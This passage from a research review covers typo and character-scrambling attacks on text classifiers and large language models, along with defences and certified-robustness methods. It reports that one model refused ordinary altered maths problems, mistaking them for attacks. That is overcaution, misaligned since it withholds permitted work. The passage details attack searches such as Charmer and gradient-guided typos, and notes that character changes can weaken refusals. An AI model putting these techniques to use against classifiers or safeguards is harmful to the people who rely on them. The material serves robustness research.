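- **Background model** asks a second recognizer, which knows 78,470 words because it trained on a larger set of film reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues trained the recognizers on film reviews in which each word had one swap, deletion, insertion or neighbouring-key typo. As in the attacks, these edits changed only inner letters. In a test where every eligible word contained a random edit, the background version got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word. The larger recognizer alone got 8.7% wrong because it had to choose among so many words. After the Deadline, the best free spell checker they found, got 11.2% wrong.

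### Results under attack

Pruthi and colleagues then attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with each defence in place, using the same search as in their comparison of input formats. The table gives accuracy as a percentage when the attacker can use any of the four kinds of edit.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random edits | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
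| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recognizer, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The best recognizer recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that BERT lost to one edit, while adversarial training recovered almost none. Pruthi and colleagues found that BERT learned to handle the misspellings in its training data but not misspellings of new words. The classifier's training signal is also indirect, since each review is labeled only as positive or negative, while the recognizer is trained on the correct spelling of every word.

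With the neutral-word version, BERT scored 88.3% whether the attacker made no swaps, one or two, because swapping inner letters never changes the recognizer's input. Accuracy fell to 78.0% after one added letter and 74.0% after two. All of these edits left each word's first and last letters unchanged, as the recognizer requires, so the results don't cover attacks that change them.

An ordinary spell checker can make a model easier to attack. Under attacks that make one edit, the spell checker After the Deadline raised BERT's accuracy by 21 points but lowered a small word-level classifier's accuracy from 58.6% to 55.8%. Without the checker, most misspellings reach that classifier as UNK, the unknown-word token, whereas a wrong correction gives it a real word with the wrong meaning.

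On 200 sentence pairs from the paraphrase task, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 60.0% after one edit and 31.0% after two. With pass-through, accuracy was 84.5% after one edit and 81.5% after two. With the neutral word, it was 82.5% in both cases, and with After the Deadline, it was 75.8% and 61.6%.

### Sensitivity

The neutral-word version makes about half as many errors again as the background version, yet it protected BERT slightly better. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues measured how many different inputs an attacker can still produce after the recognizer has done its work. They call this the recognizer's sensitivity:

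$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\bigl(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\bigr)}{n}\right].$$

The attacker's edits turn the sentence $s$ into $n$ versions, $s'_1$ to $s'_n$. The recognizer $W$ processes each version, $V$ turns the output into the classifier's input tokens, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over sentences.

Suppose an attacker has ten misspellings of "beautiful", and the recognizer restores six and outputs UNK for the other four. The background model then gets two of those four right.

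| Version | What BERT receives | Wrong words | Different inputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | "beautiful" six times, four misspellings | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| Background | "beautiful" eight times, "bountiful", "brutal" | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Neutral word | "beautiful" six times, "a" four times | 4 | 2 | 20% |

The background model makes the fewest mistakes, but one of them is turning a misspelled "beautiful" into "brutal", and an attacker who can try all ten misspellings needs only one that works. Substituting the neutral word removes "beautiful" from the review without adding anything harmful.

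BERT's measured sensitivities follow the same order, at 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for the background model and 11.3% for the neutral word. A word-level classifier treats a misspelling as UNK anyway, so passing it through gives the attacker no extra advantage. For that classifier, pass-through and the neutral word have the same sensitivity (11.3%) and the same accuracy under one edit (63.2%). The background model has a higher sensitivity (13.1%) and a lower accuracy (59.6%).

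BERT did only two points better with the neutral word than with the background model, and only half a point better under two edits. But the three smaller classifiers also did better with the neutral word, so chance is a less likely explanation. Three versions of one recognizer are still too few to show how sensitivity and accuracy trade off in general.

Sensitivity values are only comparable for the same kind of edit. The neutral-word version resists swaps perfectly, but its sensitivity for swaps is 17.5%, which looks worse than its 0.8% for added letters. This happens because a word with six possible swaps can't score below one in six, while a word with 200 possible insertions can score as low as one in 200. The measure also ignores what the outputs mean, so "beautiful" and "brutal" would count the same as "beautiful" and "a".

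### Damage to names, rare words and dialect

Substituting the neutral word "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered paraphrase pairs from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recognizer replaced some correctly spelled names. If two sentences differ only in which company bought a factory, replacing both names with "a" makes the sentences identical. The sentiment classifier's accuracy fell by only two points, probably because whether a review is positive or negative rarely depends on a name.

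Rare words have the same problem. In the film reviews, 5.25% of the test words didn't occur in the training reviews, so a recognizer trained on those reviews could not have learned them. The neutral-word version therefore loses about one word in twenty even without an attack. The background model recovers some of these words but has a higher sensitivity than the neutral word.

A recognizer trained on standard English will also treat dialect and informal spellings as errors, even though they can carry information. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compares how people and language models judge tweets that differ only in whether one word has its standard spelling. A corrector would make the two tweets identical, so a model could not respond to the difference. Researchers have measured this kind of damage much less than damage to names, so it is hard to say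 how often it changes a model's answer.

### Language models as correctors

A language model can use the rest of the sentence to choose between possible words. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, tested ten spelling correctors and found that many made too little use of context. Training on realistic misspellings in whole sentences, rather than on random edits, raised the share of errors corrected by 9 percentage points. Using word vectors that depend on context raised it by another 3 points.

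Larger models have widened the lead over traditional checkers. Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, trained language models on up to 5,000 sentences in each of nine languages. They scored corrections with

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the corrector's changes that are right and $R$ is the share of errors that it fixes. The score gives more weight to $P$, because they consider it worse to spoil a correct word than to miss an error. In French, Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored 87.2 out of 100, compared with 47.0 for the checker JamSpell and 36.7 for ASpell. A Gemma model with only 270 million parameters beat ASpell in every language where they could run both, and JamSpell in every language except Bulgarian.

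Language models do less well as correctors without such training. *EXECUTE* (2025) cites one study in which they had difficulty with Kazakh spelling and another in which they did worse than specially trained models in Chinese. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025) reports that language models also tend to replace unusual but correct wording, including proper nouns, with something more common. In one of its examples, a writer had typed the wrong first character in 升学宴, a party for a student who is moving up to a higher school. The model changed the second character instead, which made it a birthday party. Researchers who used a language model to correct answers in a German word-association study tried to prevent such changes through their prompt, printed in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026). It tells the model to change as little as possible and to leave correctly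 spelled names and foreign words alone.

None of these scores measure whether correction helps the model that then uses the text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with random typos in 10% of the words. The tasks were school maths problems and yes/no questions about a passage. In self-repair, the model rewrites the text before answering. The table gives correct answers out of 100, converted from the shares of the loss reported in the paper.

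| Text | Passages, wrong keys | Passages, swaps | Maths, wrong keys | Maths, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without typos | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| With typos | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| After a spell checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| After self-repair | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spell checker changed the result by at most four questions up or down, which could easily be chance. When the model repaired the text itself, its score collapsed by more than chance would easily explain. It had rewritten parts of the passages that the questions depended on. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the text instead, the score recovered for wrong keys in passages but did not change in the other three tests.

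Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that first looks for words the tokenizer has split unusually. It found most of the damaged words, but restored only 67 to 70% of them and didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of four models on either task. They argue that a fluent wrong word does more harm than a broken one, which at least shows that something is wrong. Pruthi and colleagues' system avoids fluent wrong guesses by using a neutral word.

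A spelling corrector can't detect a swap that turns "15" into "51" in a maths problem, because both are valid numbers. On the maths problems, typos in numbers changed 77% of right answers to wrong ones, compared with 33% for other typos. A human reader couldn't recover the original number either, so part of this loss is not a failure of correction and wouldn't count as the result of a character-level attack.

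Korean has similar typos. Its letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, and leaving out the last letter of 감 (*gam*) gives 가 (*ga*), another valid syllable. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran misspelled exam questions through KoGEC, a Korean grammar corrector, before four language models answered them. The largest gain for any model and kind of typo was 0.5 percentage points, and the largest loss was 2.2. KoGEC repaired some simple errors but left others unchanged. It turned one heavily misspelled question about accounting information into a fluent question about information. KoGEC's developers designed it for grammatical errors, so a corrector trained on jamo typos might do better.

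Tests against deliberate attacks look more favourable, though they mix misspellings with other changes. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-Reasoner, a language model that reasons in steps, to clean attacked texts before GPT-3.5 classified them. The attacks' average success rate on three tasks fell from 37.3% to 24.2%. The cleaner corrected "gaol" to "goal" in a question about New Year's resolutions, which the context supports. It also changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" because the rest of the review seemed positive. Guan and colleagues present this as a successful defence, and the attack probably had inserted "hate". But the cleaner would have no way to tell whether the word came from an attack or from a reviewer with mixed feelings, and the same review complains that the ending "kind of ruined it".

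Another method hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps from context, without first finding the misspellings. This may remove an attacker's edit along with the word that contains it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that the method improves accuracy under DeepWordBug and two attacks that replace whole words. It may also replace a correct word that the context can't predict, such as a name or a number.

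## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them, and can protection be proved?

With the word recognizer in front of it, BERT still labelled 75% of film reviews correctly after an attacker made one edit to each. But the attacker could make at most two edits per review, change only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and use only lower-case English letters. Someone trying to get past a filter can ignore these rules.

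Researchers therefore test a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. Many defences fail this test. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that, months before a 2018 machine-learning conference, stronger attacks had already defeated six of the nine defences accepted for it. Researchers broke another thirteen soon afterwards. Those defences dealt with adversarial examples in general, but defences against misspellings have a similar record.

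### Weak attacks and exhaustive search

A weak attack can make a defence look far better than it is. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) found this with small character-level classifiers. The attacker could replace up to three letters in a film review, or two in a news item, each with a letter from a neighbouring key. The researchers could test every permitted version of each text, since even the longest review had only 1,436,026. The table compares accuracy (in percent) under HotFlip with accuracy under this exhaustive search.

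| Training | Reviews, clean | Reviews, HotFlip | Reviews, every version | News, clean | News, HotFlip | News, every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| With random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |

On film reviews, the exhaustive search showed that the adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 25.8%. HotFlip had lowered its accuracy by only four points, which made the defence seem almost completely effective. The model had learned to resist the edits that HotFlip tends to choose, but many others still worked. In one case that HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the model's prediction from negative to positive.

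### One typo in every word

An exhaustive search is impossible under looser rules. Jones and colleagues kept the rule about inner letters but let the attacker make one edit in every word, including short ones. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 permitted versions, such as "thae mvie wis misreable", and an average film review has about $10^{97}$.

The experiments tested BERT on six tasks. One was judging film reviews, and the others involved pairs of texts, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. The attack was a beam search that went through the text word by word. It was deliberately limited to four random typos for a short word and to deletions for a longer one. The table shows average accuracy.

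| System | Clean text | Under the beam search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with the word recognizer | 78.2% | 35.3% |

Neither defence helped much, since choosing labels at random would score about 47% on these tasks. The recognizer did best on film reviews, with 53.2%, far below the 75% it achieved when the attacker could make only one edit. Robust accuracy is probably much lower still.

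### Robust encodings

Jones and colleagues avoid the risk of wrong corrections with robust encodings, which put words that share a typo into the same group and give the model only the group. The system computes $g(\alpha(x))$, where $\alpha$ turns the sentence $x$ into a list of groups and $g$ is the classifier.

They illustrate the method with the words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". The typo "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. Similarly, "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", "abot" from "abet" or "about", and "abrut" from "about" or "abrupt". The system assigns each typo to the most common word it could have come from, so if every word has its own group, an attacker can make "aunt" look like "at" by writing "aut". If all five words share a group, no typo has any effect, but the model can't tell "at" from "about".

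A compromise is to group "at" with "aunt" and "about" with "abrupt", and leave "abet" alone. If these five were the only words in the vocabulary, an attacker could make each word appear as this many different groups:

| Grouping | at | aunt | abet | about | abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Compromise | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All five together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

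Under the compromise, only "abet" is still open to attack, and it is so rare that this seldom matters. Jones and colleagues call this kind of protection stability. For a grouping $C$, they define it as

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|,$$

where $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$ and $|B_\pi(w_i)|$ is the number in the table. Maximising stability alone produces very large groups. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but they would end up together because each shares one with "abet".

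The other objective, fidelity, measures how well the groups preserve differences between words:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2.$$

Here $v_i$ is the one-hot vector of word $w_i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average vector of its group, weighted by frequency. If one word in a two-word group accounts for a share $p$ of the group's uses, the average squared distance is $2p(1-p)$. If "at" accounts for 99% of the uses and "abet" for 1%, the distance is about 0.02. For two equally common words, it is 0.5. The formula therefore allows a common word to share a group with rare ones but discourages groups with several common words.

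The final objective is $\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$, with $\gamma=0.3$. An algorithm starts with 100,000 common words in separate groups and repeatedly merges the pair of groups whose merger most improves the objective, until no merger improves it. BERT then receives the most common word in each original word's group instead of the original word, both in training and in use.

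This design lets researchers calculate robust accuracy exactly. Suppose a sentence has four words, whose permitted spellings fall into one, one, three and two groups respectively. BERT can then receive only $1\times1\times3\times2=6$ different inputs, however many typos the attacker can choose from. Running BERT on all six shows whether any permitted typo changes the answer. For 66% of the film reviews, every permitted version produced the same input. The share fell to 25% in the least favourable task, but even there most examples had fewer than nine possible inputs. In the 0.009% of cases with more than 10,000 possible inputs, Jones and colleagues assumed that the attacker would succeed.

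Average robust accuracy was 71.3%, more than twice the recognizer's score on a much weaker test. Changing four words was enough to bring accuracy down to this level, and altering every word lowered it no further.

Robust encodings lowered overall accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%. On film reviews it fell from 93.8% to 83.1%. The drop was larger, from 84.6% to 69.1%, in one of the tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another, probably because the answer can depend on a single word. The recognizer also lowered overall clean accuracy, to 78.2%, which is only about two points higher than with robust encodings.

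The defence loses less accuracy if the attacker can only rearrange inner letters. Words then need to share a group only if they have the same first and last letters and the same inner letters in any order, like "salt" and "slat". With groups built for this attack, the system scored 81.4% with or without scrambling, while an attack using beam search reduced ordinary BERT to 15.7%.

### Charmer

Robust encodings protect against every edit that the rules permit, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker breaks the rules. Their attack, Charmer, treats each character and each gap, including those at both ends of the text, as a position. A text of $L$ characters therefore has $2L+1$ positions, or eleven for "Hello". Charmer can replace or delete a character, or insert a new one in a gap.

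Charmer first puts a space in each position in turn (or deletes the character there if it is already a space) and records how much this helps the attack. It measures success with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f(S),y)=\max_{\hat{y}\neq y} f(S)_{\hat{y}}-f(S)_y,$$

where $f(S)_y$ is the model's score for the right label. The loss is negative as long as the right label has the highest score, and the attack succeeds when it reaches zero. Charmer keeps the 20 most promising positions, tries every character of the alphabet in each, and makes the edit with the highest loss. If the model still gives the right label, Charmer ranks the positions again, because the first edit may have changed which ones matter. It can make up to ten edits, or twenty in a news item.

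With the ranking, Charmer needs about 1,300 runs of the model for each edit. Trying every character at every position would take about 12,000, because the film reviews average 214 positions and the alphabet in that test has 55 characters.

On BERT and RoBERTa, Charmer succeeded on 97 to 100% of the examples in each of five tasks. Fooling BERT on a film review took an average of 1.47 edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta released in 2023, using a faster version of Charmer that keeps only one position. It succeeded on 95.5% of film reviews, with 2.55 edits on average, and on 93.5% and 97.1% of the examples in two other tasks. DeepWordBug succeeded about half the time in each of these three tasks. The altered texts were much less effective against models they were not made for.

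Some of Charmer's successes are doubtful because it has no rule against edits that turn one word into another. It changed "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits", which arguably changes the meaning. Most edits affect the meaning less. The most common ones insert punctuation, such as a bracket or a dollar sign, which readers would notice but could usually ignore.

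### Lifting the restrictions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then ran Charmer on film reviews with each defence in place. They began with five restrictions that they attribute to earlier tests and lifted them one at a time. The table shows the share of correctly labelled reviews on which the attack succeeded.

| Rule lifted | Word recognizer | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
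| Only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| First letter must stay | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Last letter must stay | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Words under four letters must stay | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| No word altered twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The recognizer did badly even with all the restrictions in place, as it had in the tests by Jones and colleagues. Robust encodings held up almost perfectly under the restrictions but failed completely without them. Allowing edits to short words made no difference to robust encodings because Jones and colleagues had already allowed edits to words such as "the", contrary to the list of restrictions.

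The most damaging change was to allow characters other than lower-case letters, which let the attacker split a word with a space. When Charmer changed "charming" to "ch rming", the recognizer treated it as two words and produced "cold running". Robust encodings turned "asto nding" (from "astounding") into "also nothing". Both defences process text word by word, so they depend on the attacker leaving word boundaries intact. The 2026 phishing campaign showed that real attackers don't do this.

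Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not rebuild the groups for the new rules, so these results don't prove that the idea behind robust encodings is wrong. A developer could allow for changes to the first and last letters, but many more words would then share typos, as "cat" and "hat" do. The groups would have to be larger, and accuracy on clean text would probably fall. Inserted spaces are harder to cover because the system encodes each word separately.

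Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training a more promising defence. Their evidence is limited, because they tested the adversarially trained BERT against only one edit per review. The training examples also have to contain the kind of change the attack makes. Training on replaced words left BERT about as vulnerable to a single character edit as before. The attack succeeded 67% of the time with this training and 64% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

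### Interval bounds

Showing that a model is safe requires a proof, called a certificate, because even a strong attack can miss inputs that would fool the model. Certified accuracy is based on such proofs. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues construct one by calculating how far every number inside the network could change when the input is altered.

Suppose a unit in the network computes $2a-b$, and the permitted edits can move $a$ anywhere between 1 and 2 and $b$ anywhere between 0 and 3. The unit's output must lie between $2\cdot1-3=-1$ and $2\cdot2-0=4$. The method computes such intervals layer by layer to get a lower and an upper bound for each label's score. If the lower bound for the right label is above the upper bounds for all the others, no permitted edit can change the answer. The calculation takes only two passes through the network, however many versions of the text exist.

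The starting intervals need some care. If they allowed every letter to change at once, they would be far too wide to prove anything. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues start from the vectors of all texts with a single substitution. If $x_0$ is the original and $p^{(m)}$ is one of these texts, they stretch the difference by the number of permitted substitutions, $\delta$:

$$z^{(m)}=x_0+\delta\,(p^{(m)}-x_0).$$

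The region between these points contains every text with up to $\delta$ substitutions. It also contains many points that don't correspond to any text, so the proof is stricter than necessary.

The intervals still become too wide in an ordinarily trained network. In the example above, the lowest output requires both $a=1$ and $b=3$, and perhaps no real text produces that combination. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the intervals narrow. They add a second term to the usual training loss, calculated as if the right label had its lowest possible score and every other label its highest.

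With this training, the network classified 74.2% of clean film reviews correctly, and 73.1% under every permitted combination of three substitutions. For news items with two substitutions, the figures were 87.6% and 87.1%. Clean accuracy on reviews was almost six points lower than with ordinary training, but robust accuracy was nearly three times as high as with adversarial training. (Jones and colleagues give the robust accuracy on reviews as 74.9%, which is actually the adversarially trained model's score under HotFlip.)

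The guarantee covers only substitutions of up to three letters, and each letter has just one permitted replacement. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so there are 26 ways to change one letter, 325 ways to change two and 2,600 ways to change three, which add up to the 2,951 versions that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues report. If the permitted replacement for a letter is the key to its left, the proof doesn't cover a typo that uses the key to its right.

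The networks were also tiny, with a single layer of 100 pattern detectors followed by one to three simple layers. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues expect looser bounds in deeper networks. Jones and colleagues add that the method doesn't work with BERT, because a typo can change the number of tokens and the bounds are too hard to compute for one type of unit that BERT uses.

### Random deletion

RS-Del provides a guarantee for insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in the input. It deletes each character with probability $p$, runs a classifier on what remains, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label.

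To see why this helps, suppose that an attacker substitutes $r$ characters. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the remaining text is one that the original could also have produced. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share $1-p^r$ of the votes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions. If the right label wins a share $\mu$ of the votes on the original text, its share on the altered text is at least

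$$\mu-1+p^r.$$

With two labels, the answer is safe as long as this is above one half. The largest safe number of edits, the certified radius, is therefore

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

Computing $\mu$ exactly would require trying every possible set of deletions. RS-Del instead estimates a lower bound from about a thousand random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

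Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested RS-Del on a detector of malicious software, where the "characters" are the bytes of a program. The detector, MalConv, is a convolutional network, but the method needs only a classifier's predictions and would work with any model. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the system correctly classified 96.5% of unaltered programs, compared with 98.9% for MalConv alone. For 91% of the programs, the classification was correct and guaranteed not to change under any 128 edits. On another collection of programs, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9%, and the guarantee typically covered only 68 byte edits.

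This success doesn't carry over easily to ordinary text. Under the formula, even if every vote goes to the right label, a guarantee against one edit requires $p$ to be at least 50%, and a guarantee against three requires about 79%. The film reviews in the Charmer tests average about 106 characters, so at 79% only about 22 would remain, scattered across the review. A program file is so long that even 0.5% of it can be more than a thousand bytes. RS-Del therefore looks better suited to long documents than to short messages, though none of these studies tested it on either.

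### Lipschitz bounds

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes a certificate for the same three kinds of edit that requires no random samples. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let $g_{y,\hat{y}}(S)$ be the margin by which the score of the predicted label $y$ exceeds that of another label $\hat{y}$ for the text $S$. The method calculates a number $G_{y,\hat{y}}$ for which

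$$|g_{y,\hat{y}}(S)-g_{y,\hat{y}}(S')|\leq G_{y,\hat{y}}\cdot d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S,S')$$

holds for every other text $S'$. One edit can therefore change the margin by at most $G_{y,\hat{y}}$. Dividing the margin by this number gives the certified radius, and with more than two labels the smallest result counts:

$$k^*_y(S)=\min_{\hat{y}\neq y}\left|\frac{g_{y,\hat{y}}(S)}{G_{y,\hat{y}}}\right|.$$

If the right label leads by 2.4 points and one edit can change that margin by at most 0.9, dividing 2.4 by 0.9 gives 2.67. The answer is therefore safe against any two edits, but not necessarily against three.

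The constant depends only on the network, so a developer can calculate it once and use it for every text. But it must allow for the worst edit to any text, which may be far worse than the worst edit to the text being checked. As with interval bounds, the network needs special training before the method can certify a useful share of texts. The method applies to the same family of convolutional networks that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used, not to BERT or large language models.

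### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the attacks it specifies, and these differ between methods. Robust encodings work with BERT and allow a typo in every word, but their guarantee doesn't cover even a single inserted space. Edit-distance certificates cover an inserted space, and even a zero-width space or a Cyrillic look-alike if the model's alphabet includes that character. But an attacker who puts a zero-width space after every letter of a review makes about a hundred edits without visibly changing the text, far more than a certificate seems able to cover for such a short text.

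A larger radius isn't always desirable either. Three character edits turn "This film is good" into "This film is bad". A classifier that labels both sentences correctly can't have a three-edit guarantee for either, because the guarantee would require both to get the same label. This change has the same edit distance as three harmless typos, so a developer who wants stronger guarantees has to define more precisely which edits leave the meaning intact.

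## How do large language models cope with typos and scrambled text?

None of the proofs described so far covers a large language model, so the evidence comes from tests. These tests measure different abilities, such as restoring the correct spelling, answering correctly despite the errors, and behaving as the model would with clean text. A model can do well at one and badly at another. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a scrambled problem about a train journey. GPT-4 worked out the facts correctly but made an arithmetic mistake, answering 13.75 hours instead of 12.5. A model can also get as many answers right on text with errors as on clean text, while changing its answers to many individual questions.

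### Restoring scrambled text

Cao and colleagues took 418 sentences from news stories of March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They scrambled the words in three ways, keeping the first and last letters in place, keeping only the first, or moving all the letters. The heaviest scrambling turned "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament" into "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna". The models had to write out the original sentence. If $s_i$ is the original, $z_i$ the scrambled version and $r_i$ the model's attempt, the recovery rate is

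$$R=1-\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Lev}(s_i,r_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Lev}(s_i,z_i)},$$

where $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the edit distance. A perfect restoration scores 100%, and the rate is negative if the attempts are further from the originals than the scrambled sentences were.

GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% for all three kinds of scrambling. When every letter could move, it reduced the average edit distance per sentence from about 135 to 4.8. The other models did worse as the scrambling became heavier. On fully scrambled text, no open model had a positive recovery rate without worked examples in the prompt, not even the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

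GPT-4 could also use scrambled text without restoring it first. On multiple-choice maths problems, scrambling all the words but leaving the numbers intact lowered its accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

These results are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested newer models on maths problems altered in 13 ways, including rearrangements of the characters on the page. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Layout sometimes made a large difference. Gemini scored 99% when the text followed one winding pattern horizontally and 65% when the same pattern ran vertically.

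Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the altered problems, so the loss doesn't show that it couldn't decode them. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* attributes the refusals to safety training that makes the model mistake strange-looking text for an attack. But random character changes can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Why scrambling often leaves the meaning intact

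A model that ignores the order of a word's letters can't tell "form" from "from". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, investigated why such models still work fairly well. (Typoglycemia is a popular name for the ability to read scrambled words.) They sorted the letters of every word in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English, and counted how many became identical to another word.

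| | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Words that become identical to another | 1,372 | 13,904 |
| Share of the vocabulary | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Occurrences in the corpus | about 2.5 million | about 36 million |
| BERT picks the right word from context | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Sperduti and Moreo conclude that ambiguous words are relatively rare. They are rare in the vocabulary, but when all letters move, they make up more than a third of running text because they include common words such as "with", "how" and "there". A reader or model then depends heavily on context.

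The last row of the table comes from a test of how much context helps. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word and compared BERT's scores for the possible originals. BERT scored "cloud" higher than the much more common "could" in 99.9% of the sentences where "cloud" was right, so its scores didn't just reflect word frequency. It did badly when both words suited similar sentences, and scored "spectre" higher than "sceptre" only 39% of the time. But the surrounding words were all spelled correctly, so the test overstates how much context would help in a sentence scrambled throughout.

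They also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, one on normal text, one on text with each word's inner letters sorted, and one with all letters sorted. Across eight language tasks, the normal model averaged 0.712, the inner-sorted model 0.675 and the fully sorted model 0.694. With four times as much training, the inner-sorted model reached 0.709, while the fully sorted model stayed at 0.694. Both did poorly at judging whether sentences were grammatical, scoring 0.106 and 0.072 after the shorter training, compared with 0.195 for the normal model.

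These tasks therefore seem to require little information from letter order. But sorting always turns "person" into "peorsn", so a model can learn "peorsn" as if it were an ordinary word. A random scramble is harder for an ordinary language model, which may never have seen that string before. Sperduti and Moreo didn't test any recent large language model.

### Typos chosen to break reasoning

Random typos often fall on words that hardly affect the answer. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for typos that spoil a model's step-by-step reasoning. In one example, "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has" made a model reverse the relation between the number of novels someone wrote this year and last year.

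The search uses the model's gradients. It aims for the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", which Gan and colleagues chose because it works as a target for any question. If $T$ is this reply and $Q'$ is the misspelled question, the search tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(T\mid Q').$$

In each round, the program uses gradients to find the words that most affect this loss. It then makes a batch of copies of the question, each with one random typo in one of those words. The typo can be a letter from a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. The program runs the model on every copy and starts the next round from the copy with the lowest loss. HotFlip+ chose its edits in much the same way.

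The table gives accuracy on school maths problems, in percent. Gan and colleagues searched for typos directly against the first three models. For the rest, they reused the typos they had found for Mistral-7B.

| Model | No typos | 1 typo | 2 typos | 4 typos | 8 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma, 7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
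| Mixtral, reused typos | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5, reused typos | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4, reused typos | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

Deliberately chosen typos lowered accuracy much more than random ones. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 27.1% with four chosen typos but only to 39.2% with four random ones. Gemma-7B did no worse with four random typos than with none.

Gan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's small drops in performance to a human level of comprehension, but their test can't support this because they didn't test human readers for comparison and chose the typos to fool a much smaller model. A search against GPT-4 itself might have found more damaging ones, since the Charmer attack also did much less damage to models it hadn't searched against.

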